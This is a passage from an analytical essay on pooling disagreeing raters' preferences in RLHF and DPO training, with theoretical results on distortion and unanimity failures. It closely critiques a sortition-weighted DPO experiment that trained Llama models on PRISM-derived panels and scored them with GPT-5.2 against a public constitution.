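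Matching the panel to the population doesn't solve this. In the example, y has lower average utility than the alternative once its opponents exceed about 9 percent of the population, but it keeps winning comparisons until they reach nearly 20 percent. Their true share is 10 percent, so a panel that matches it reproduces the error. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly and badly hurts those who need the money. A larger share of low-income raters would help, but each of their comparisons would still count the same as one from somebody who barely cares.

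Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad this can get. They suppose that each person's utility for each answer lies between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers x to y with probability sigmoid(s × (u(x) − u(y))). The number s (which they write as β) sets how decisively people choose. Distortion is then

best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model,

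taken over the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that the model may deliver only a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

If each person gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about s/2. Without a limit on drift from the reference model, RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about s when s is large, and at most a constant times s². With a limit on drift, their distortion can grow exponentially with s, and it can be unbounded for a given s if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. Nash learning, which does not give each answer a single score, stays at about s/2 in all these settings.

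These are worst-case guarantees, and typical losses could be much smaller. The measure also rests on the assumption that people's utilities can be added together, which is as much moral as technical. Someone who thinks each person should have one equal vote may see no error in the 56 percent result.

Better data could recover some of the lost information. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, in some simple models, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population. Response times can also indicate how strongly someone feels. PRISM's original slider scores may already contain some of this information.

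### A restricted reward can reverse a unanimous preference

When every rater ranks one answer above another, pooled training gives the preferred answer the higher reward, provided the model can score each answer independently. Real reward models can't, because they use shared parameters to generalize to new text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that, under this constraint, the answer every rater prefers can fail to get the higher reward, even when every rater ranks all the answers.

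They study linear rewards, which multiply each of an answer's features by a learned weight and add up the results. Their example uses two features, called detail and clarity here. Answer a has detail 2 and clarity 1, b has 1 and 1, and c has 0 and 0. Seventy percent of raters value both features equally and rank the answers a, b, c. The other 30 percent dislike detail and rank them c, b, a. The best-fitting linear reward gives detail a weight of about 0.58 and clarity a weight of zero, because using clarity as well would not improve the fit.

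Suppose each answer also has a near-copy. The copy of c has very slightly less detail than c, and it gains a little more in clarity than it loses in detail. Both groups prefer the copy to c, one because the gain outweighs the loss and the other because the copy has less detail. But if the copies are close enough to the originals, adding them hardly changes the learned weights. Detail still has a positive weight and clarity a weight near zero, so the copy scores below c.

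Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the overall size of the reward's weights. When raters disagree, large weights increase the training loss because they produce confident predictions that some raters contradict. Within that limit, common comparisons and those between very different answers have the most influence on the weights, while a unanimous preference between two nearly identical answers has very little influence.

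Unanimity can still fail with more flexible rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. Ge and colleagues show that every linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can also violate unanimity. Their Copeland-based rule avoids this by treating unanimous preferences as constraints. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another algorithm, which produced fewer violations than linear Bradley–Terry training.

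Changing the data can also help. Hollender and Kraiczy restore unanimity for linear rewards, under further assumptions, when the comparisons are spread evenly across all directions of the feature space and the two answers are the same distance apart in every pair. Developers can only approximate such data.

All these results prove that failures can occur, but they do not estimate how often they occur in a large reward model. Unanimity is also rare among many raters with different values. The results matter mainly because they show that even when a panel agrees completely on a pair, the trained reward may not rank the pair the same way.

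### Direct training must throw disagreement away to find the average

Suppose a developer wants the model that maximizes average utility, minus the usual drift penalty, and knows that raters fall into several types with different rewards. Shirali and colleagues find that a loss like DPO's can find this model if one rater of every type labels every pair, but that this approach has a serious drawback.

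Their loss uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. Let d_u be type u's reward for y minus its reward for the alternative. The probability that all types choose y is the product of sigmoid(d_u) over the types, and the probability that they all choose the alternative is the product of sigmoid(−d_u). Since sigmoid(d)/sigmoid(−d) = e^d, the ratio of the first probability to the second is e raised to the sum of the d_u. The unanimous pairs therefore determine the sum of the types' preferences, including their intensity, and dividing by the number of types gives the average.

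If two types are equally common, and one prefers y by 0.5 while the other opposes it by 5, both choose the alternative about 37.5 percent of the time. Both choose y about 0.4 percent of the time. The ratio of the second rate to the first is e^(−4.5), which correctly reflects the second type's stronger preference. But the loss discards the other 62 percent of labeled pairs, on which the two types disagree. With ten types, each evenly split, only about 0.2 percent of pairs would be unanimous.

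Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of rater and Bradley–Terry choices, any direct loss that is consistent, meaning that it finds the right model given unlimited data, must ignore every pair of answers on which raters disagree. The proof covers losses that, like DPO's, depend on the answers only through the probabilities that the new model and the reference model assign to them. A developer who wants to use all the labels must therefore accept the wrong target or give up direct training.

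They tested their loss on Llama-3-8B, using simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The loss raised agreement with the true average reward from 67.4 to 71.7 percent for directly trained models, and from 89.6 to 93.9 percent for reward models. However, they resampled the simulated raters' choices on each pair until all three agreed, so the experiment measured the benefit of unanimous labels but not the harm from discarding most of the data.

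One compromise is a correction to DPO that needs only pairs of comparisons known to come from the same person, which PRISM's rater IDs could supply. It moves the result closer to the average but may not reach it. Another is to train a reward model for each type of rater, average the models' scores, and relabel the data with the averages. This uses every comparison, but the developer has to know the types and train a model for each one.

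### How reward models score split pairs

In theory, a reward model should give equal scores to two answers that divide raters evenly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Diverging Preferences* (2024) that reward models did not do this. They trained models on MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five, and compared the models' confidence on new pairs where raters had agreed and new pairs where they had split. The table gives the average probability that the Bradley–Terry models assigned to the answer they favored.

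| Dataset | Labels used in training | Raters agreed | Raters split |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Majority | 0.786 | 0.798 |
| MultiPref | All votes | 0.669 | 0.663 |
| HelpSteer2 | Majority | 0.751 | 0.722 |
| HelpSteer2 | All votes | 0.718 | 0.678 |

Training on all the votes lowered the reward model's confidence everywhere but barely separated the pairs that split raters from the rest. When Zhang and colleagues treated a small gap in scores as a sign of disagreement, they did slightly worse than chance at identifying these pairs. The theory assumes unlimited votes on each pair, but a real reward model has to predict disagreement about new answers from the text alone.

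Later work supports part of this finding. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained newer Llama models on four datasets with several judgments per pair. Using vote shares as labels gave smaller score gaps than using majority labels. Majority labels tended to make the predicted probabilities less accurate, although they sometimes helped the models pick the preferred answer. With MultiPref, majority labels raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 71.7 to 75.9 percent. On another benchmark, PPE-P, they raised the probabilities' average squared error from 0.236 to 0.295, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always predicting 50 percent.

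Vote shares make the scores less overconfident. But a small gap between two answers' scores can mean either that raters find the answers about equally good or that they are divided into camps with strong opposite views. With only one score per answer, these cases can't be told apart, and a language model trained on those scores will treat them alike.

### The case for pooling

Some of pooling's advantages come from the same properties that cause the problems above. Borda count favors answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Shirali and colleagues present this as a drawback, using an example about summary length. One type of reader values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. A second type swaps the values for long and short, and a third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an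 average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium, yet DPO prefers medium.

But a medium summary has some value for every reader, while a long or short one has none for two of the three types. A developer who cares about the worst-off reader would choose medium too. The usual complaint is that the results are bland, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that Borda-like averaging may be one reason models can feel like "the safe average".

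How well a compromise works depends on what the raters disagree about. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in the samples that Zhang and colleagues examined by hand, contributing to 38 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. A medium-length answer is often a reasonable compromise in those cases. It's harder to find a middle position when one rater thinks the model should refuse a request and another thinks it should comply.

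Pooling also gives everyone the same standard. Shirali and colleagues note that a single model may be preferable when a shared idea of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, and may be the only option when the developer doesn't know what type of user is asking. When raters are all judging the same fact, their disagreements are mostly noise, and averaging more ratings gives a better estimate.

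The last advantage of pooled training is that it can use every available comparison and needs no demographic information. Most public preference datasets lack that information, so pooling is the only one of the four schemes that a developer can apply to them.

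## How did models trained on each panel rank against one another?

Sana and colleagues trained a language model under each of the four schemes and had another AI model rank the models' answers. The Hard Panel variant, which learned from the fewest comparisons, came first, followed by US-Rep, the Soft Panel, Full PRISM and, last, a copy with no preference training. The order was the same at three model sizes, although some of the gaps were small.

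### Training the variants

Sana and colleagues started from three of Meta's Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). At each size, they trained four variants with DPO and kept the original model, called Base, as a fifth competitor. They chose models without instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Instruction tuning builds in a developer's ideas about good answers, which would have been hard to separate from the effect of PRISM's raters. Models without it are less fluent in conversation, so Sana and colleagues treat the results as relative changes and not as a measure of chatbot quality.

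The datasets for Full PRISM and the Soft Panel each contained 57,750 comparisons, compared with 9,541 for US-Rep and 5,737 for the Hard Panel. The Hard Panel met all its demographic quotas, with no category more than 4.4 percentage points from its target.

Every variant received 3,538 training updates, enough to go through Full PRISM twice. For the smaller datasets, Sana and colleagues drew comparisons at random with repetition, so each Hard Panel comparison came up about 20 times on average and each US-Rep comparison about 12 times. The variants therefore differ in how often each comparison was repeated as well as in whose preferences they learned. The ranking stayed the same, though, when Sana and colleagues shortened the training of the 8B Hard Panel and US-Rep variants.

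### A test written by members of the public

A fair comparison needs a standard that doesn't come from PRISM's raters, because otherwise a variant could score well by matching the people who supplied its training data. Sana and colleagues used a list of 75 principles for chatbot behavior that came from about 1,000 US adults. Researchers call such a list a constitution, after Constitutional AI, a method for training a model to follow written principles.

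To produce the list, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*) recruited 1,002 people through a survey company and balanced the sample on age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't balance it on race because the company's tools didn't track it. They also screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, after a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Of these attributes, the Hard Panel has quotas only for age and gender.

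Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, choosing "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". After 30 votes they could add statements for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275.

To choose among these statements, Huang and colleagues used an algorithm that sorted participants by their voting patterns into two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members. A statement's score was the estimated share of the first group who agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the second. If everyone in the larger group but only half of the smaller group supports a statement, about 82 percent of participants agree with it, but its score is 0.5. They set the cutoff at 0.723 to get 95 distinct ideas, the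 same number as in the constitution that Anthropic used for its Claude models.

They then merged similar statements and reworded the results as instructions for choosing between two answers. Some of the 75 clauses are fairly specific, such as the one that favors answers accessible to people with disabilities. Others, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities," leave much to the judge's discretion.

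The method used to select the constitution's clauses removed the statements that most divided the two groups, so the test covers principles that most participants accepted and leaves out many of the questions on which Americans disagree. Huang and colleagues gave participants example statements at the start, including one that AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities, but the final list has no such clause. The clauses also overlap. At least eight concern truthfulness or misinformation, and because the test weights every clause equally, this topic makes up more than a tenth of it.

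Huang and colleagues wrote the public's constitution to train a model, and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested, and the two did about equally well on language and mathematics. But Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely a model followed its constitution. Sana and colleagues needed such a measure, and used an AI model's judgments.

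### Fifteen thousand rankings

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 self-contained questions for each clause, 3,000 in total. Every variant answered all of them, always choosing the most probable next piece of text to keep chance out of the answers. Sana and colleagues also added rules that stopped variants from writing further turns of the conversation after their answers.

GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question from best to worst. It did this five times per question, with the answers shuffled each time, which produced 15,000 rankings. Each ranking contains ten head-to-head results, for a total of 150,000.

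The table gives each 8B variant's Borda average, which is the average number of other variants it beat per ranking. The score can range from 0 to 4, and a variant that did no better or worse than the rest would score 2.

| Variant (8B) | Borda average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 2.459 | 2.437 to 2.480 |
| US-Rep | 2.118 | 2.097 to 2.139 |
| Soft Panel | 2.006 | 1.986 to 2.025 |
| Full PRISM | 1.930 | 1.909 to 1.950 |
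| Base | 1.488 | 1.463 to 1.514 |

Head-to-head results make the size of these differences clearer:

| Comparison (8B) | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel against Full PRISM | 61.8% | 60.2% to 63.4% |
| Hard Panel against US-Rep | 57.6% | 56.1% to 59.2% |
| Soft Panel against Full PRISM | 52.0% | 50.6% to 53.4% |

The Hard Panel clearly led Full PRISM but still lost nearly four comparisons in ten. The Soft Panel won only about 52 comparisons for every 48 it lost, and the lower end of its interval is close to an even split. In the later version of the paper, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the Hard Panel also ranks first on PRISM.

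The intervals in the first table are probably too narrow. Sana and colleagues estimated them by resampling the 15,000 rankings as if they were independent, but the five rankings of each question are usually similar. For the win rates, they resampled whole questions, which is more realistic. Neither kind of interval includes the variation from drawing a different panel of 145 people or repeating the training.

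### Six ways of combining the rankings

The winner can depend on the voting rule, so Sana and colleagues combined the rankings in six ways:

- **Borda** gives the averages in the first table above.
- **Copeland** normally counts how many of the others a variant beats in a majority of rankings.
- **Kemeny–Young** chooses the order that agrees with the largest number of head-to-head results.
- **Bradley–Terry** fits a strength for each variant to the head-to-head results.
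- **Plackett–Luce** extends Bradley–Terry to whole rankings, by supposing that the judge picks a winner with probability proportional to strength, then picks second place from the rest in the same way, and so on.
- **Mallows** supposes that there is one central order, and that a ranking is less likely the more pairs it reverses.

All six gave the order Hard Panel, US-Rep, Soft Panel, Full PRISM, Base. For the 8B variants, the Kemeny–Young order also stayed the same in all 1,000 resampled sets of rankings.

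This is weaker support than six separate confirmations would be, because several of the methods do nearly the same calculation. Sana and colleagues computed the Copeland score as wins minus losses over all the individual rankings, without first taking the majority result for each pair of variants. Each variant took part in 60,000 head-to-head comparisons, so this score always equals 30,000 × (Borda average − 2) and gives the same order as the Borda average. For example, the Hard Panel's Copeland score of 13,762 matches its Borda average of 2.459, apart from rounding.

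Bradley–Terry is also close to Borda here. Sana and colleagues fitted it to 30,000 results, one for each pair of variants on each question, each apparently decided by the majority of GPT-5.2's five rankings. Because every pair was compared equally often, the method gives the same order as a Borda count taken after a majority vote on each question.

Kemeny–Young and Mallows overlap too. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) notes that the most likely central order in a Mallows model is the Kemeny order, and proves that finding it is computationally hard in general, even with only three rankings. But five variants have only 120 possible orders, so Sana and colleagues could check every one. The ordinary Copeland rule, which they did not use, might not have added much either, because it gives the same order as Kemeny when the pairwise preferences are consistent enough,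 according to *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026).

Even quite different ranking methods often agree when there is plenty of data. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied 72 ranking methods to 20 models that had each attempted competition mathematics problems 80 times. Depending on the competition, between 19 and 34 of the other methods gave the same order as average accuracy. The agreement in Sana and colleagues' experiment makes it unlikely that the choice of counting rule produced the order, but it doesn't make the underlying rankings more reliable.

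Two of the methods also describe how strong the order is. The fitted Plackett–Luce strengths imply that the 8B Hard Panel variant comes first in about 28 percent of rankings, compared with 20 percent for Full PRISM and 11 percent for Base. If all five variants were equally good, each would come first 20 percent of the time.

The Mallows model leads to a similar conclusion. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) gives the probability of a ranking as proportional to e^(−λd), where d is the number of pairs that the ranking reverses relative to the central order. Sana and colleagues fitted a λ of 0.219 for the 8B variants, so each additional reversal makes a ranking about 20 percent less likely. A typical ranking therefore reverses about four of the ten pairs, compared with five by chance. The central order is well established as an average, but it is a poor predictor of which variant will best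 answer a particular question.

### How the gaps change with model size

The 1B and 3B variants ranked in the same order as the 8B variants. Sana and colleagues report that sortition's advantage grows with model size, based on comparing the Soft Panel with Full PRISM and the Hard Panel with US-Rep. Both gaps do grow in their score tables. The table below gives these and three other gaps in Borda average.

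| Gap in Borda average | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Panel over Full PRISM | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| Hard Panel over US-Rep | 0.157 | 0.242 | 0.341 |
| Hard Panel over Full PRISM | 0.486 | 0.556 | 0.529 |
| US-Rep over Full PRISM | 0.329 | 0.314 | 0.188 |
| Full PRISM over Base | 0.063 | 0.100 | 0.442 |

The Hard Panel's lead over US-Rep more than doubles between 1B and 8B, which supports the claim that it pulls further ahead of US-Rep in larger models. Most of that growth comes from US-Rep falling further behind pooled training (Full PRISM). The Hard Panel's lead over Full PRISM changes much less and is slightly smaller at 8B than at 3B, so it doesn't grow steadily with model size.

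Gaps in Borda average are also hard to compare across sizes. The five averages always add up to 10, and the gap between two variants depends partly on how each did against the other three. Base did far worse at 8B than at the smaller sizes, so the trained variants shared more wins. Three sizes are very few for establishing a trend, and the 8B model comes from a different Llama release (3.1) than the other two (3.2).

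The Soft Panel's advantage is least certain in the small models. At 1B, its interval runs from 1.861 to 1.900 and Full PRISM's from 1.823 to 1.862. These intervals overlap slightly, and they are probably too narrow. The two variants' Bradley–Terry intervals overlap at both 1B and 3B. In 6 percent of the resampled sets of 1B rankings, the order of the five variants changed.

### How consistent was the judge?

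Sana and colleagues compared the five rankings that GPT-5.2 gave for each question. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of answers that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.776, so two rankings agreed on about 89 percent of pairs. They measured agreement on the top choice with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.710, and two rankings for the same question picked the same winner roughly 77 percent of the time.

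GPT-5.2 ran at temperature 0, which minimizes randomness, so the disagreements probably come mainly from the shuffled order of the answers. Its rankings were fairly stable under reshuffling, but people might have ranked the answers differently. Two rankings of the same question typically differ on about one pair in ten, while a single ranking differs from the overall order on about four in ten. Most of the variation around the overall order therefore comes from differences between questions. GPT-5.2 preferred different variants on different questions, and its preferences on each question were fairly consistent.

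Language models used as judges can favor answers based on where they appear in the prompt. Without this bias, the answer in each position would rank first 20 percent of the time. The actual rates ranged from 17.9 to 22.4 percent across positions. These differences should have had little effect on the results, because random shuffling gave every variant about the same share of good and bad positions.

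Length is a greater concern because shuffling can't remove its effect. The longer answer won 53.7 percent of 149,290 head-to-head comparisons. Length correlated weakly with rank, at −0.056 for characters and −0.044 for words, with the negative values meaning that longer answers tended to place nearer the top. Kirk and colleagues instructed the 21 models to answer in 50 words or fewer to try to keep length from swaying PRISM's raters, but the variants trained on those answers could still produce answers of different lengths.

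Sana and colleagues conclude that length doesn't explain the main ranking. This is convincing for the Hard Panel, which won 61.8 percent of its comparisons with Full PRISM. If length had the same effect in every pairing, a variant that always gave the longer answer would win only 53.7 percent. The conclusion is less convincing for the Soft Panel, which won 52.0 percent against Full PRISM. On the same assumption, length alone could explain that lead if the Soft Panel's answers were longer in about 77 percent of comparisons.

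## Why did the smallest panel come first, and how far can that result be trusted?

The Hard Panel's lead is puzzling because its loss, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, equals the Soft Panel's loss, so the two have the same target. Among the 8B variants, the Hard Panel's Borda average was 0.453 points above the Soft Panel's, while the Soft Panel's was only 0.076 points above Full PRISM's.

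Meeting the demographic quotas can't alone explain this. A category's share of the soft weights is the sum of its members' inclusion probabilities divided by 145, which is also its average share of seats on a hard panel. Every panel in the lottery meets the quotas, so the soft weights do too. If meeting the quotas alone had lifted the Hard Panel half a point above Full PRISM, the Soft Panel should have risen by about as much.

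### Two hypotheses about the lottery

Sana and colleagues suggest two reasons why the Hard Panel beat US-Rep, both based on how LEXIMIN selects people. LEXIMIN raises the lowest inclusion probabilities, which gives people with rare combinations of attributes a real chance of a seat, so the panel may cover viewpoints that a fixed subset misses. It also gives people with the same attributes the same chance of selection, which may limit the influence of unusual raters.

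The Soft Panel uses the same lottery, so it has both properties, arguably more fully, because it includes every rater in proportion to their chance of selection. A single hard draw, by contrast, can give one of two people with identical attributes a share of 1/145 and the other zero. If these properties explained the Hard Panel's lead over US-Rep, the Soft Panel should also have beaten US-Rep, but it finished 0.112 points behind. Sana and colleagues leave the cause open and propose testing other sortition algorithms.

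### Twenty passes against two

Every variant received the same number of updates, so those with less data repeated it more often. Judging by the dataset sizes, the Hard Panel variant made roughly 20 passes over its data, US-Rep 12, the Soft Panel and Full PRISM 2 each, and Base none. The scores follow the same order.

Repeating training data can help a model for reasons unrelated to whose preferences it learns. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models that had not been instruction-tuned on worked solutions to reasoning problems, keeping the number of updates fixed. One model averaged 39 percent on three hard benchmarks after 32 passes over 1,600 examples, and 17 percent after a single pass over 51,200. Much of the gain came from learning to finish answers, since models completed 24 percent of them after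 one pass and about 89 percent after 32. Solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, so the benefit depended little on the content being right.

Sana and colleagues also started from models without instruction tuning, and their smallest variants fit this pattern. At 1B, Full PRISM beat Base by only 0.063 points after two passes, while US-Rep beat Base by 0.392 after twelve. At 8B, Full PRISM beat Base by 0.442 after just two passes, and US-Rep's advantage over Full PRISM was smaller. Small models may need more repetition to learn to answer well.

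The evidence from DPO itself is less favorable to this explanation. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, DPO training raised a model's test accuracy in one condition from 36.5 to 46.6 percent after one pass and 54.4 percent after two. Three more passes added only 1.4 points. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), a second pass did not consistently improve DPO on Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models that Sana and colleagues used. In both experiments, more passes also meant more updates, so they don't isolate the effect of repetition as Kopiczko and colleagues did. Repetition can also do harm. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), one model's instruction-following score fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight.

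Sana and colleagues also checked whether the variants trained on small datasets had simply changed more. They measured how far each 8B variant's parameters had moved from the starting model, as a percentage of the parameters' overall size. They then retrained the Hard Panel and US-Rep variants with fewer updates, so that both moved about as far as the other two.

| Variant (8B) | Updates | Passes (inferred) | Parameter change | Borda average |
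|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 3,538 | 20 | 0.275% | 2.459 |
| Hard Panel, shortened | 2,200 | 12 | 0.242% | 2.437 |
| US-Rep | 3,538 | 12 | 0.291% | 2.118 |
| US-Rep, shortened | 2,100 | 7 | 0.236% | 2.122 |
| Soft Panel | 3,538 | 2 | 0.235% | 2.006 |
| Full PRISM | 3,538 | 2 | 0.240% | 1.930 |

The order stayed the same, and the scores of the two retrained variants hardly changed. This largely rules out the size of the parameter change as the explanation. It doesn't rule out repetition, because the shortened runs still made about 12 and 7 passes, compared with 2 for the Soft Panel and Full PRISM. If most of the benefit of repetition comes between the second pass and the seventh, this check would not have detected it.

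The table makes repetition a less likely explanation for the Hard Panel's lead over US-Rep. The shortened Hard Panel run and the full US-Rep run both made about 12 passes, yet their scores differ by 0.319 points. The scores come from separate sets of rankings, but US-Rep scored almost the same in both.

Adding the effects of demographic weighting and repetition doesn't produce the observed order either. The Soft Panel and Full PRISM had the same number of passes, so weighting seems to add about 0.076 points. The Hard Panel and the Soft Panel share a lottery, so repetition would have to account for the 0.453 points between them. US-Rep had nearly as much repetition, so it should have beaten Full PRISM by about 0.45 points even if its demographic matching had no effect. Its actual lead was 0.188. The effects add up only if US-Rep's raters suited the test about 0.27 points worse than the whole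 pool did, which would be odd for American raters and a test written by Americans. Borda averages don't add up exactly, and weighting might matter more when training is repeated. Still, the mismatch suggests that something about the particular 145 people in the Hard Panel may have helped.

### One draw, and no random panel

Sana and colleagues drew only one panel by lottery. The results at three model sizes don't show what would have happened with another panel, because all three Hard Panel variants learned from the same dataset. The 145 people may by chance have held opinions closer to the constitution than a typical panel's.

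The smallest panel may also have supplied more useful comparisons. In a PRISM conversation, the opening answers came from different models, while the two answers at each later turn came from the same model. Kirk and colleagues found that the later answers were more alike and received closer scores. A panel whose members held shorter conversations would therefore supply a larger share of clear comparisons. Participants also wrote their own prompts, and Kirk and colleagues found that people with different backgrounds raised somewhat different topics, so changing the panel changes the subjects a model trains on as well as the preferences it learns.

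A small subset can do well if it contains the right comparisons. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) tested subsets of 5 to 50 percent of a preference dataset, chosen by how difficult the pairs were for a model, and found little benefit beyond 10 to 15 percent. The Hard Panel kept 9.9 percent of PRISM's comparisons. Its quotas were not based on difficulty, so it had no systematic advantage from selecting such pairs, but the paper's result shows that discarding nine tenths of the data need not hurt performance much.

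Four additional runs would help separate the explanations:

| Additional run | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Several more panels from the same lottery | Whether the lead depends on these 145 people |
| 145 raters drawn at random, without quotas | Whether the quotas matter, or any small group would do |
| About 5,700 comparisons sampled using the soft weights, with 20 passes | Whether repetition raises the score when the target stays the same |
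| The whole pool, with each person counted equally | How much of the soft gain comes from counting people instead of comparisons |

The random panel is the most important omission. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the Hard Panel's lead over Full PRISM comes from its demographics and how much from its size. If random panels of 145 also scored around 2.4, the quotas would have contributed little.

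The comparison with US-Rep has further problems. US-Rep matches fewer attributes than the Hard Panel and doesn't count each person equally. It also comes entirely from PRISM's US sample, while only 39 percent of the Hard Panel does. If the test mainly rewarded closeness to American opinion, US-Rep's all-US sample should have given it an advantage. The Hard Panel's additional quotas might have outweighed that advantage, but the Soft Panel had the same quotas and still finished behind US-Rep.

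### What the AI judge measured

GPT-5.2 wrote the test questions and ranked the answers. If it misunderstood a clause, it could have written questions that missed the clause's point and then rewarded answers that missed it too. Shuffling the answers and repeating the rankings can't reveal such errors, because GPT-5.2 would probably make them every time. All six methods of combining the rankings would inherit them.

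Sana and colleagues defend their use of AI judging by citing earlier work in which strong AI judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. But AI judges that agree with people on which chatbot answer is better may not agree with them on which answer best follows a principle that the public endorsed. People didn't rank the answers in this experiment, and Sana and colleagues list human judging as future work.

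General answer quality is a particular concern with models that haven't had instruction tuning, which can ramble or miss the question. A judge may prefer a clear, complete answer whichever principle it is supposed to apply. Training that improved a variant's fluency could therefore raise its score on most of the 75 clauses without bringing its values closer to the public's. Results for each clause would help test this. If the Hard Panel's lead were about the same on clauses about clarity as on clauses about fairness, better answers in general would be the simpler explanation.

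### How wide the margins of error should be

The Borda intervals are probably too narrow because GPT-5.2's five rankings of each question aren't independent. The usual correction is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1).

Here n is the number of measurements in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. The width of an interval grows with the square root of the design effect.

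The win-rate intervals do allow for this dependence between results, and they are wider because of it. If all 15,000 results were independent, the interval for the Soft Panel against Full PRISM would extend about 0.8 percentage points on either side of 52.0, but the reported interval extends 1.4 points. For the Hard Panel against Full PRISM, the figures are 0.8 and 1.6. The Borda intervals should therefore probably be about twice as wide as reported. At 8B, the Soft Panel's interval would then just touch Full PRISM's, while the Hard Panel's would still be far from both.

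Even the wider intervals may be too narrow, because the questions also come in groups of 40, one group for each clause. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that related questions also violate the assumption of independence. Even a correlation of 0.03 within groups gives a design effect of about 2.2, which would widen the interval for the Soft Panel against Full PRISM from 50.6–53.4 percent to about 49.9–54.1 percent, a range that includes an even split. The Hard Panel's win over Full PRISM is much more certain. Even if all 40 questions for a clause always gave the same result, its interval would be about 52 to 72 percent and would still exclude an even split.

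The correction might be smaller. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, resampling whole groups of related pairs gave intervals 11 to 27 percent wider than resampling single pairs, and the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples. If the same held here, the Soft Panel's win rate would stay just above 50 percent.

The shortened runs also show how easily the smaller gap can change. Sana and colleagues didn't retrain the Soft Panel or Full PRISM variants for that check, but when the two competed against the retrained variants, the Borda gap between them fell from 0.076 to 0.066. The gap between their Bradley–Terry scores fell from 0.087 to 0.054, and the intervals for those scores, which had been separate, overlapped.

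### The missing retraining test

None of these intervals covers the chance variation in training. Repeating the training with a different random seed, the number that determines choices such as the order of the examples, produces a somewhat different model. Resampling the judge's rankings can't measure this variation, because every resample uses answers from the same trained models.

Variation between seeds can be larger than the test's sampling error. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent, a range of 7.7 points, on a test with a sampling error of plus or minus 3.4 points. Every difference between training recipes that they had been trying to explain was smaller than that range. They used supervised training and a different type of model,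 so their figures don't transfer directly.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a closer comparison. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, the starting point for Sana and colleagues' largest variants, on survey answers in which Democrats and Republicans differ. They applied DPO after supervised training and repeated the process with three seeds. Of the model's answers that matched one party's majority, they measured the share that matched the Democrats'. This share typically varied by 2.3 percentage points (one standard deviation) between seeds. The Soft Panel's lead over an even split was only 2.0 points, although the 2.3-point figure can't be applied to the panels directly because the share isn't a win rate.

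A formula that Kirouane and Petrocheilos use shows how many repeats would be needed. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5 percent significance level, when retraining moves scores by a standard deviation of σ, each variant needs about

2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²

runs. Suppose σ were 0.05 Borda points. Reliably detecting the 0.076-point gap between the Soft Panel and Full PRISM would take nine or ten runs of each. For the Hard Panel's 0.453-point lead over the Soft Panel, a single run would be enough, though only for this one panel. Testing the hard scheme in general would also require new draws, which could vary much more.

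The Soft Panel beat Full PRISM at all three model sizes, which partly makes up for the lack of repetition. If the two schemes were equally good and the three results independent, this would happen one time in eight. That is mild support, and all three comparisons used the same raters, questions and judge.

### Results from a second dataset

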